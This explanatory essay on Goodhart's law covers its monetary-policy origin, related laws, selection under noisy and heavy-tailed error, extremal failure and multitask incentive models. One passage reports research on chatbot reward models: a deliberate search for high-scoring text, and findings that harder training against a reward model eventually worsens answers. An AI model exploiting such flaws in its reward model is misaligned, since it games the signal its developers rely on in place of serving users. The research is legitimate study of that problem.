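# Goodhart's Law: why maximising one measure distorts results, why faster feedback can make it worse, and whether several measures are a remedy

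## What Goodhart's law says and where it came from

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number people use as a guide tends to become a worse guide once they start aiming at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about the money supply in 1975. People now cite it in arguments about schools, hospitals, company bonuses, scientific publishing and the training of artificial intelligence.

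Suppose an education ministry wants children to learn. Learning is the **goal**, the thing wanted, whether or not anyone can measure it. The ministry cannot observe learning directly, so it sets a test and uses the average score as a **measure**, a number that stands in for the goal. At first, the ministry uses the score only for information. Once it ties budgets or head teachers' pay to the score, the score becomes a **target**, a measure that choices or rewards depend on.

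A measure never matches its goal perfectly. If M is the measure and G is the goal, both on the same scale, then M = G + **discrepancy**. If a child's reading merits 60 marks but the child gets 65 because the passage happened to be about football, the discrepancy is 5. Discrepancy can come from luck, as it does here, from skills that the test leaves out, or from cheating.

**Optimisation pressure** is how hard people try to do well on a measure. It grows with the size of the reward, the number of options they search through and their ability. A school that risks closure is under more pressure than one that risks a poor write-up in the local paper. The pressure works through an **incentive loop**, in which teachers act, a test measures the results, the ministry rewards or punishes the teachers, and they adjust before the next round. Some adjustments help children learn more. Others are **gaming**,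 which raises the score without serving the goal, for example by drilling one question format or altering answer sheets. Most people who cite Goodhart's law are thinking of gaming, though Goodhart's own case involved very little of it.

### The Bank of England and the money supply

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists disagreed about how much the quantity of money in an economy mattered. Much of the dispute was about the demand for money, which is the amount that households and firms choose to hold in cash and bank deposits at a given level of income and interest rates. If that amount was predictable, a central bank could use it to guide policy. The Bank assigned Goodhart to find out whether it was. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the British figures showed a fairly stable relation between money demand, income and interest rates. The results came out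 in 1970.

They mattered in practice because the Bank wanted to end the direct limits on bank lending that the authorities had imposed almost continuously since 1939. If people reliably held less money when interest rates rose, the Bank could drop the limits and slow the growth of money by raising rates instead. The Treasury feared an explosion of credit but gave way, and the new system began in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The equation failed after about two years. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, even though rates reached 13% in the autumn of 1973.

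Goodhart puts much of the blame on the reform, whereas critics blamed lax policy. The reform encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying interest close to market rates. A rise in interest rates had once made deposits less attractive to hold, but now the return on deposits rose too. At the extreme, some well-placed companies could arguably profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. In an invented example, a company that borrows £1 million at 12% and deposits it at 12.5% earns £5,000 a year, and broad money rises by £1 million although nobody has bought anything. The increase is a by-product of banks seeking market share and companies seeking an easy profit, and nobody has manipulated the statistics.

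Narrow money, a smaller total, continued to match the equations' predictions. Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad. Between 1972 and 1974, equations for the demand for money predicted poorly in most developed countries, and they almost always did worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide. In a joking footnote at a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..."

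*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings.

The evidence behind the footnote was thin. In a later reference article, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" and concedes that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have disturbed such relations anyway. He also mentions that each country tended to choose whichever total had so far shown the most stable relation with incomes. That weakens the case further, because the relation that looks most stable out of several will look that way partly by luck, and would probably have become less stable even if no central bank had tried to use it.

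### How the slogan arose

The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), not from Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, who in 1996 had stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's paper, *‘Improving ratings’*, is about the spread of official audits of teaching and research in British universities, which Strathern thought did more than monitor academic work and could endanger it. Extracts in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* show Strathern tracing the habit of measuring performance to a 1792 proposal to mark all examination answers numerically, which would give people a number to try to raise.

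The new wording is easier to remember, but it is a broader claim, because it is about the measure itself rather than a relation between two quantities, as Goodhart's was. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that it is false as a general statement. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections was likewise a good measure of progress against smallpox. Davies argues that trouble starts when people target something they believe is related to what they care about, because the thing itself is harder to measure. This seems right, though gaming can spoil even a direct count, as Davies also allows. If officials lose their jobs over smallpox cases, some cases will go unreported, and the reported count will fall below the true one.

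### Campbell, Lucas, cobras and surrogation

In casual use, "Goodhart's law" also refers to several other ideas. The closest is Campbell's law, after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who was concerned with how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a paper from the mid-1970s, states two "pessimistic laws" in one sentence. The more a social indicator counts in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence describes a relation that stops holding, while Campbell's also gives a cause, people with a stake in the number, and includes damage to the activity being measured. The blogger alexwlchan makes much the same distinction in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, and suspects that people in the technology industry who cite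 Goodhart usually mean Campbell.

Campbell's examples show both a measure and the process it monitors being corrupted. Chicago had many precautions against fraud in its elections and very few in its census, yet people there distrusted the vote and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently no political decision had depended on the census. Police forces under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, did more than keep bad records. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that one researcher believed the burglar had not committed. This corrupted justice as well as the clearance rate. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

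There is some dispute over whether Goodhart or Campbell came first. Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell did, since versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, agree that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. Campbell has the better claim to the idea as most people now use it, which is about scores and the people judged by them. But Campbell in turn cites a 1956 essay by V. Ridgway on the harmful effects of performance measures, and studies from the same decade of Soviet factories that met weight quotas by making only their heaviest goods.

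The Lucas critique comes from economics and needs no scores at all. Robert Lucas, later a Nobel laureate, argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations in economic models summarise people's decisions, that people decide partly on the basis of the policy they expect, and that a change of policy will therefore change the equations. One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of his own goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for them has grown or whether all prices are rising, so he produces a little more. In simplified form:

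output above normal = 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The 0.5 is invented. While people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% brings output 1% above normal, and an economist looking at past data will conclude that each extra point of inflation raises output by half a per cent. If the government acts on this by holding inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%, the term in brackets falls to zero, and the extra output disappears.

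This is close to what Goodhart described, but it adds a theory. It also offers a solution, because an economist who models how people respond to a publicly announced rule can still forecast its effects. Steele calls Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two for that reason. Goodhart considers his law more general because it also covers how the authorities behave, since they may overlook manipulation of a target so they can claim success.

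The cobra effect occurs when an incentive worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. In the story behind the name, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", and it is safer to treat it as a fable. The cobra effect requires a worse outcome, whereas Goodhart's sentence describes the breakdown of a statistical relation, which can happen without such harm.

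Surrogation is a mistake in thinking in which managers lose sight of what a measure represents and act as though the measure were the thing itself, for example by treating a customer survey score as customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who study management accounting, introduced the word in 2012. Tying pay to the measure makes surrogation worse, but later experiments by Tayler and others found it even where managers earned nothing extra for a better number. A head teacher who has come to believe that a test score is the same as learning may be honest, but may do as much harm as a teacher who knows the difference and alters answer sheets.

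### Three readings of the law

"Ceases to be a good measure" can mean three different things, and people who cite the law often slide from one to another.

The mildest reading is that the measure becomes uninformative. Suppose two schools have learning levels of 60 and 40, and test scores equal to those levels. After a year of test targets, learning has risen to 65 and 45, and both schools score 80. Parents can no longer use the score to tell the schools apart, yet children in both have learnt more. Strathern's own example was that the more everyone expects a good examination result, the less well the result distinguishes between candidates. A measure can also remain useful after a relation it was part of breaks down. After Goodhart's equation failed, broad money still rose and fell ahead of inflation, and nearly all British monetarists (economists who held that the quantity of money drives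 prices) became more convinced that it was the measure to watch.

The other two readings concern the goal, which may stop improving or may get worse. Invented figures for a single school show where they part:

| Pressure on the school | Score (M) | Learning (G) | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Light | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Firm | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Heavy | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| Extreme | 90 | 45 | 45 |

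Going from light to firm pressure raises the score by ten points but does not improve learning. Heavy pressure lowers learning to 52, which is still better than with no target. Pushing a measure past the point at which the goal starts to fall is called **overoptimisation**. Only extreme pressure, which lowers learning to 45, leaves the children worse off than if the ministry had never set a target. The **strong form** of the law is the claim that enough optimisation always leaves the goal worse off than no optimisation would have.

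Careful writers mix these readings too. Manheim and Garrabrant, who sort the causes into four kinds, begin with measures pushed until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which covers both a goal that stops improving and one that gets worse. They then define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship, which can happen without either. The remedy depends on which problem has occurred. A ministry that has only lost its source of information can buy another, such as a second test with no rewards attached. If the target is making children learn less than they would without it, a second test will only reveal the damage, and the ministry has to weaken the target or drop it. Inflated scores alone do not show which has happened.

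### Three claims

Much of the advice that people draw from Goodhart's law rests on three claims that go beyond anything in the 1975 footnote:

1. Maximising a single measure eventually damages the goal.
2. A stronger or faster incentive loop increases the damage.
3. Optimising a **basket** of measures, meaning several at once, whether added up with weights or each held above a minimum, prevents it.

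Some of them could be true and others false. For example, a single measure might do harm only under more pressure than any real school or firm faces. "Stronger" and "faster" also mean different things. A ministry can double the bonus for good scores, or it can leave the bonus alone and test every month instead of every year, which shortens the **cycle time**, the time that one turn of the loop takes. McIntyre (2000) suggested a link between speed and harm by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, where a measurement over a shorter time disturbs the system more. This analogy is weak evidence about how teachers or banks behave.

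People disagreed from the start about whether using several measures would help. Campbell wrote that he and many other commentators assumed that several indicators, "all recognized as imperfect", would ease the problem, but that Ridgway doubted it. Campbell did not resolve the disagreement or give evidence for either side.

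## Choosing the highest score: chance error, extreme errors and unfamiliar conditions

The claim that maximising a single measure eventually damages the goal is easiest to examine where nobody can cheat. Suppose an education ministry tries 100 existing schemes for teaching reading, each in one school, and adopts the one whose pupils' marks rise most. The publishers hear about the contest only when it is over, so they cannot tailor their schemes to the test. The optimisation pressure comes entirely from the number of schemes the ministry compares.

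Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a measure can fail. In **regressional** failure, the measure contains some error, so picking high scores also picks options with large positive errors. In **extremal** failure, the chosen options are so unusual that the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal failure, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In adversarial failure, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. Regressional and extremal failure require only selection, so either could still disappoint the ministry.

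Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates regressional failure with basketball. Height helps, but the best player at the time was 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse. Someone who picks a team by height alone gets good players, but not the best ones.

### Chance error on a bell curve

Let G be the true benefit of a reading scheme, in marks relative to the average scheme. Suppose G follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). A trial in one school adds a chance error, because some classes have a good year and others have flu. Suppose this error is independent of G and also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The measured benefit is then M = G + discrepancy, where the discrepancy is due entirely to chance.

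If a scheme scores 4, its benefit and its luck must add up to 4. Both vary equally, so the best guess splits the score evenly and puts G at 2. In general:

expected G = M × variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of the error)

Had the error's variance been 3, only a quarter of any score would have been real. With both variances at 1, the winning scheme looks like this on average:

| Schemes tried | Winner's score (M) | Winner's true benefit (G) | Discrepancy |
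|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The gap between M and G keeps growing as the search expands, and a minister who promises parents a gain of 5.4 marks will deliver about half of it. But the children still do better each time the search expands. If the ministry could observe G directly, the best of 100 schemes would bring a gain of 2.5 marks and the best of 10,000 would bring 3.9. Selecting on M brings 71% of that gain in both cases, which matches the correlation of 0.71 between M and G. Returns diminish, since trying a hundred times as many schemes adds only about 0.9 of a mark when selecting on M, and at some point the extra trials will cost more than they are worth.

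The measure does become less informative among the highest scorers. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all schemes, but about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers and about 0.22 among the top one in 10,000. The top schemes are all good, and chance error has raised all their scores. Those scores are a poor guide to which scheme is best. So the mildest reading of "ceases to be a good measure" is true here, but the stronger readings, that the goal stalls or gets worse, are false.

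Some people think that is too little to count as Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, argues that the regressional case is not an example of the law at all. That objection is fair when applied to the slogan, but less so when applied to Goodhart's own evidence. Some of the later disappointment there was regressional, because luck played a part in the central banks' choice of a definition of money.

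### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the winner's inflated score the **optimiser's curse**, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest case has three options that are all worth zero, each with an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) whose error follows a bell curve with variance 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, and is about 2 for 30 options in a calculation reproduced in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

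The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the highest score is then more likely to be the best one. This happens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They reported that the disappointment falls to 0.22 when the three true values are one unit apart, but their simulation had a fault. *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54. At that spacing the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment becomes negligible, at 0.07, only when the values are three units apart.

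The remedy is to mark down each score by the share of it that is probably luck, as in the formula above. If every trial is equally noisy, this shrinks every score by the same proportion, so the same scheme stays on top. The choice can change when some trials are noisier than others. Suppose scheme A gained 4 marks in a single class, where the error has a variance of 3, and scheme B gained 3 marks in a trial across many schools, where the variance is 0.5. A's expected benefit is 4 × 1/4, or 1 mark, and B's is 3 × 1/1.5, or 2 marks. The ministry should adopt B, although A has the higher score.

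Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study this problem using boxes with hidden rewards. The chooser sees an estimate of each box's reward and knows how noisy that estimate is. Earlier work had shown that picking the largest estimate is not the best policy. They propose a simple threshold rule and prove that it earns at least a fixed fraction of what someone who could see inside the boxes would earn, provided that not too many boxes are extremely noisy. All such corrections depend on knowing how large the errors are. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* warns that if this knowledge is faulty, a wide enough search will tend to find the options for which it is most wrong.

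Professionals overlook the curse too. Several countries use algorithms to assign refugees to cities. Researchers use past records to predict each person's chance of finding work in each city, then choose the assignment with the highest predicted employment. They estimate how much employment would rise using predictions from the same kind of model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built artificial data that resembled the real records, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

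The real algorithms may still be useful, but the method would show gains of that size even if they were not. One of the teams behind the published estimates has since begun to evaluate its algorithm without relying on predictions, and its preliminary results look promising. Relying on predictions to measure gains is widespread, though. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the gain with the same kind of model they had used to make the choice, and 35 used the very same model.

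### When a few errors are very large

Everything so far assumed that errors follow a bell curve, on which very large errors almost never occur. Extreme values are much more common in a **heavy-tailed** quantity, such as wealth, than in one that roughly follows a bell curve, such as height.

Suppose the ministry's trials are now perfectly accurate, except that the results of one scheme in every thousand contain a typing error, which adds anything from twenty marks to many thousands. For 999 schemes in 1,000 the measure equals the goal. The last column shows what happens to the winner:

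| Schemes tried | True benefit, bell-curve error | True benefit, rare typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

If the ministry compares ten schemes, a typing error is unlikely, and it finds a better scheme than it would with noisy trials. If it compares 10,000, there will be about ten typing errors, and the scheme with the biggest error wins. Choosing that scheme is no better than picking one at random, so the ministry would have done better to compare fewer.

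*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the contrast by looking at the most likely way to reach a very high score, where the score is the sum of true benefit and error. On a bell curve, each further step from the mean is much rarer than the one before. Fewer than 1% of values that are at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A very high score is therefore most likely to combine a fairly good option with fairly good luck. With heavy tails, each further step is hardly rarer than the last, so a very high score is most likely to come from a single huge component. If errors have heavier tails than true benefits, that component will be the error.

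In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assume that the discrepancy between M and G is independent of G, so how good an option is doesn't help predict its error. They keep only the top fraction of options by M and shrink that fraction towards zero. When both G and the discrepancy follow bell curves, the average G of the selected options rises steadily. When G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential (each extra point makes an error rarer by the same proportion), the average rises and then levels off. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, it levels off at about 0.86, and stricter selection beyond that point only favours larger errors. When the discrepancy follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the average rises, then drops sharply and returns to its level before selection.

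They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, selection may start to do harm once the fraction selected falls below √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. This expression equals the spread of the discrepancy divided by the spread of the goal. The limit is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any measure of a school or a hospital could reach.

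The rule leaves out constants that depend on the exact shape of the tail, so these limits could easily be several times too high or too low. The rule also fails for bell curves. There, a correlation of 0.71 gives a limit of 100%, which means the ministry should not select at all, yet choosing the best of 10,000 schemes worked well. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power law too, with a thinner tail than the discrepancy's, selection became harmful only once they selected about one option in four million. Still, a high correlation across all options is weak evidence about the top few. For example, the typing errors could stay in a data set for years, unnoticed by anyone who checked a sample of 50.

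*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, heavy-tailed, and heavier-tailed than the goal by a sufficient margin, then as the required score rises, the goal's expected value eventually returns to the average it would have without selection. If the discrepancy's tail thins out faster than an exponential distribution's and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value rises without limit.

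Heavy tails in the goal itself make the highest scores more reliable. If a few start-up companies will end up worth a thousand times more than the rest, and investors' errors are nowhere near that large, then a company with an enormous score is very probably one of the few. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the measure then matches the goal almost perfectly among the highest scores. This complicates the obvious remedy of capping scores. A cap of 20 marks would stop the typing errors from winning by thousands of marks. But Kwa and colleagues point out that returns in financial markets are heavy-tailed, and capping a trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to pursue the largest gains and avoid the largest losses, which are real.

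### Falling below the starting point

With heavy-tailed errors, the average G of the ministry's chosen schemes fell back to its starting level but not below it. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, gives a short proof that the average never falls below that level when the error is independent of the goal. Suppose the pass mark is 10. Schemes with an error of exactly 7 pass if G is at least 3, so the pass mark removes the worst of them and cannot lower their average. Schemes with an error of 100 nearly all pass, so their average barely changes. Whatever the size of the error, selection cannot lower the group's average G. Because the error is independent of the goal, each group began with the same average G as the whole collection, so the schemes that pass must on average be at least as good as a random one.

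Thomas and Kwa call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that ending up where you started is no catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that the starting point may itself be bad, and that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a system losing one skill entirely while learning another. The proof settles one question about the strong form of the law: independent error can make a search useless, and the search may cost money, but such error cannot push the goal's expected value below its starting level.

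For that to happen, the discrepancy must depend on the goal, but it need not be biased. In Arbital's example, five options are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by about $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, with estimates typically off by about $100. Each estimate is right on average, but at least one of the five less accurate estimates will usually be far above $10. The option with the highest estimate is therefore a bad one about 90% of the time, and the expected loss from choosing it is about $17. Choosing an option at random would lose only $5 on average.

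In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the discrepancy between the measure and the goal averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. As selection becomes ever stricter, the expected goal falls towards minus infinity. Checking the discrepancy's average and variance at every level would not reveal this problem.

More accurate measurement can backfire if only some options get it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, G follows a bell curve with variance 1. Options with G between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors of variance 4, while all the others are scored exactly. Only the middling options can score above their true G, so under strict selection nearly all the winners are middling, with a G of no more than 1. If every option had errors of variance 4, the winner's expected G would be a fifth of its score and would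 keep rising as selection became stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They name four outcomes according to what happens as the required score rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Shrinks to zero | Approaches its maximum |
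| Weak | Any | Stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

On this list, bell-curve error counts as benign for the ministry, and typing errors count as weak. Researchers define "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when the goal falls to its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it whenever a higher score goes with a lower goal among the top scorers, even if the goal never falls below its starting average. Both meanings differ from the strong form of the law.

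If the goal and the discrepancy together follow a bell curve, dependence turns out to be fairly harmless. Let c be their covariance, a number that is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. At high scores, Majka and El-Mhamdi show, the expected goal is roughly this multiple of the score:

(variance of G + c) ÷ (variance of G + variance of the discrepancy + 2c)

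Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy has a variance of 1. If they are independent, the goal rises on average by 80% of any increase in the score. A covariance of 1 lowers that share to 71%, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 100%. The share is always positive if the goal varies more than the discrepancy, as Majka and El-Mhamdi assume. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −25%, so higher scores mean worse options on average. But the score and the goal would then be negatively correlated across the whole population, and anyone who compared them on ordinary cases would see this before choosing an option.

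Heavy tails remove that protection. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal value is always positive and averages 1, and options with a lower goal value tend to have a larger discrepancy. For one choice of their settings, options that score above 20 have an average goal value of about 1/400. A discrepancy with a thinner tail makes the goal value fall faster, because an extreme error then requires an even lower goal value. So the rule that heavier tails are worse is sound when errors are independent of the goal, but can be false when they depend on it. This one constructed example shows that the worst outcome is possible, but doesn't show that it is common.

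Research on chatbots provides some evidence about which kind of error occurs in practice. Developers often train a chatbot against a **reward model**, a program that has learnt to predict human judgements and whose score stands in for the quality of an answer. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, for heavy tails. They used the models to score 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Most of the results looked like bell curves, with one ambiguous case. A deliberate search for high-scoring text raised the score only from about 0.3 to 2.2. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found that harder training eventually makes answers worse, which should never happen if errors are light-tailed, as these appeared to be, and also independent of quality.

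Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence. Text that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. They acknowledge other possibilities, such as heavy tails that their search may have missed because it could cover only a tiny part of all possible text. Dependence is also plausible in ordinary life, because it arises whenever raising the measure uses up time or money that the goal needs. This would happen in the ministry's schools as soon as they began to respond to the test.

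### Leaving the range in which the measure was checked

Extremal failure is a form of dependence in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is small wherever anyone has looked but large in the region where the search ends. It can occur without chance error.

Suppose some homework helps children but too much exhausts them, so that the true gain from h hours a week is 10h − h² marks. An analyst has records only from schools that set two hours or less. Over that range, a straight line of 8 marks per hour is never wrong by more than one mark, and the analyst recommends it as a measure of how well a school's homework policy works. Officials then use it to search the whole country for the school with the best policy.

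| Homework per week | Predicted gain (M) | True gain (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 16 | 16 |
| 5 hours | 40 | 25 |
| 10 hours | 80 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 96 | −24 |

Searching among schools that set five hours of homework or less finds a policy that is better than any in the records, though not as good as predicted, but extending the search to 12 hours finds one that is worse than no homework. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The true relation is the same everywhere, but the analyst has learnt a simplified version that is accurate only over the old range. They note that this also happens in machine learning when a program leaves out terms that were too small to matter in its training data.

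The relation itself may also change beyond some point, which is called a change in regime. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the air, where the ground slows the wind. Someone who had learnt the lower relation perfectly would still get the upper one wrong. An instrument can cause the same problem if it reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Height predicts basketball ability among people whose bodies work normally, but a search for extreme height leads outside that group. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk.

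One critic of Thomas and Kwa's post considers failures like these the usual worry about Goodhart's law, and so finds the post's assumption of independent error implausible. For example, a smiling face normally indicates a happy person, but it would no longer do so in a world that contained far more lifelike models of people than people. Thomas and Kwa largely agree. They told another reader that extremal failure is probably more important overall, and that they had wanted to show how much can go wrong without it.

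The usual checks on a measure miss extremal failure because they use data from the old range. Of the 53 papers that Bastani and colleagues criticised, 25 cited the accuracy of the underlying model to support their reported gains. Four went further and split their records in two, using one half to choose the policy and the other to evaluate it. That would deal with pure luck, since an option that was lucky in one half would probably not be lucky in the other. But statisticians constrain flexible models to stop them from fitting noise, which gives every such model a bias. The bias is small on cases like those in the records, but it can become large when a new policy makes choices that were rare in the past. A second model, fitted in the same way to the other half of the records, can share the bias and so confirm the false gain. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the false gain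 is arbitrarily large even though the model passes every customary test.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case in which the product itself creates the new conditions. A program recommends content to a user, asks after each item whether the user would have preferred more or less of some quality, and adjusts. The user's stated preference drifts towards whatever the program has shown so far. The designers' test is correct except that it underestimates how easily this user drifts. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the test score and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test score gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available version gave 56,539. The result depends partly on the set-up, in which satisfaction is very high when the match is almost exact and falls sharply when it is slightly off, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard it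 as compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show that, even with a correlation of 0.8, the version with the best test score can be far worse than the best one available.

A fresh trial reveals luck but not extremal failure. If the ministry retests the winner of its 100 schemes in another school, the average score will drop from 3.5 to about 1.8, which is the true benefit. A typing error is also unlikely to affect the same scheme twice. But the homework formula will give the school that sets 12 hours a score of 96 every time, so somebody has to go there and find out what the children have learnt to discover the damage.

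## What the measure leaves out

A school that sets 12 hours of homework a week takes those hours from sleep, play and time with family, none of which appears in the analyst's formula. This is why maximising a measure can produce grotesque results, not just disappointing ones. Chance error only makes an option look better than it is. But when raising the measure uses up something it leaves out, anyone who cares only about the score will give up any amount of that thing for the smallest gain in the score.

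Economists have modelled the effect of an incomplete measure using an employee with several duties, and computer scientists have modelled it using a machine that must trade off several things. The models describe the same mechanism but predict different amounts of harm.

### Paying for one task out of two

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standard tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Economic theory favoured the supporters because it usually treated effort as a single quantity that increases with pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, instead modelled a worker who has more than one task.

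In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the burden of that effort depends on the combination of tasks. The employer observes a measure of some tasks, which may include random error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to that measure. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay would no longer make up for the extra burden. The employer takes this into account when setting the bonus.

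Suppose a teacher divides the week between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. A bonus for test scores makes the teacher spend more time on basic skills. If that leaves the teacher with less time or energy, every hour of the other kind of teaching becomes harder to give, and the teacher gives less of it. Call the amount of untested teaching lost for each extra hour of tested teaching the displacement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the bonus then amounts to this:

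best bonus = (value of tested teaching − displacement × value of untested teaching) ÷ (1 + allowance for risk)

Each value is what one more hour of that activity is worth to the pupils. The allowance for risk grows with the noise in the test and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay.

Suppose each extra hour on the tested basic skills displaces half an hour of untested teaching. If an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 10, the extra hour gains 10 and loses 5. A bonus is still worth paying, but it should be about half as large as it would be if the two tasks didn't compete. If an hour of untested teaching is worth 30 instead, the extra hour gains 10 and loses 15. The best bonus is then negative, and the ministry should discourage preparation for the test.

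Even a perfect test of basic skills would leave the loss of 15 in place, because noise in the test affects only the allowance for risk. Repeated testing could reduce the chance error in the ministry's reading trials, but it would not reduce this loss.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a contractor. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure care, which includes courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. The contractor is happy to work a normal week for a flat fee and, because speed and care are equally tiring, doesn't mind how the hours are divided between them. A job done without care is worthless to the owner, even if it finishes on time.

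Say the normal week is 40 hours. Under a flat fee, the owner can ask for 25 hours of care and 15 of speed, and the contractor will work that way. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn extra, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. The bonus may even persuade the contractor to work 45 hours, but the result is worth nothing. In the model this happens however small the bonus is, and whether or not the contractor dislikes risk. The all-or-nothing result comes from the model's assumptions. A real contractor with some pride in the work would need a bigger bonus before dropping care altogether, but a smaller one would still shift effort from care to speed.

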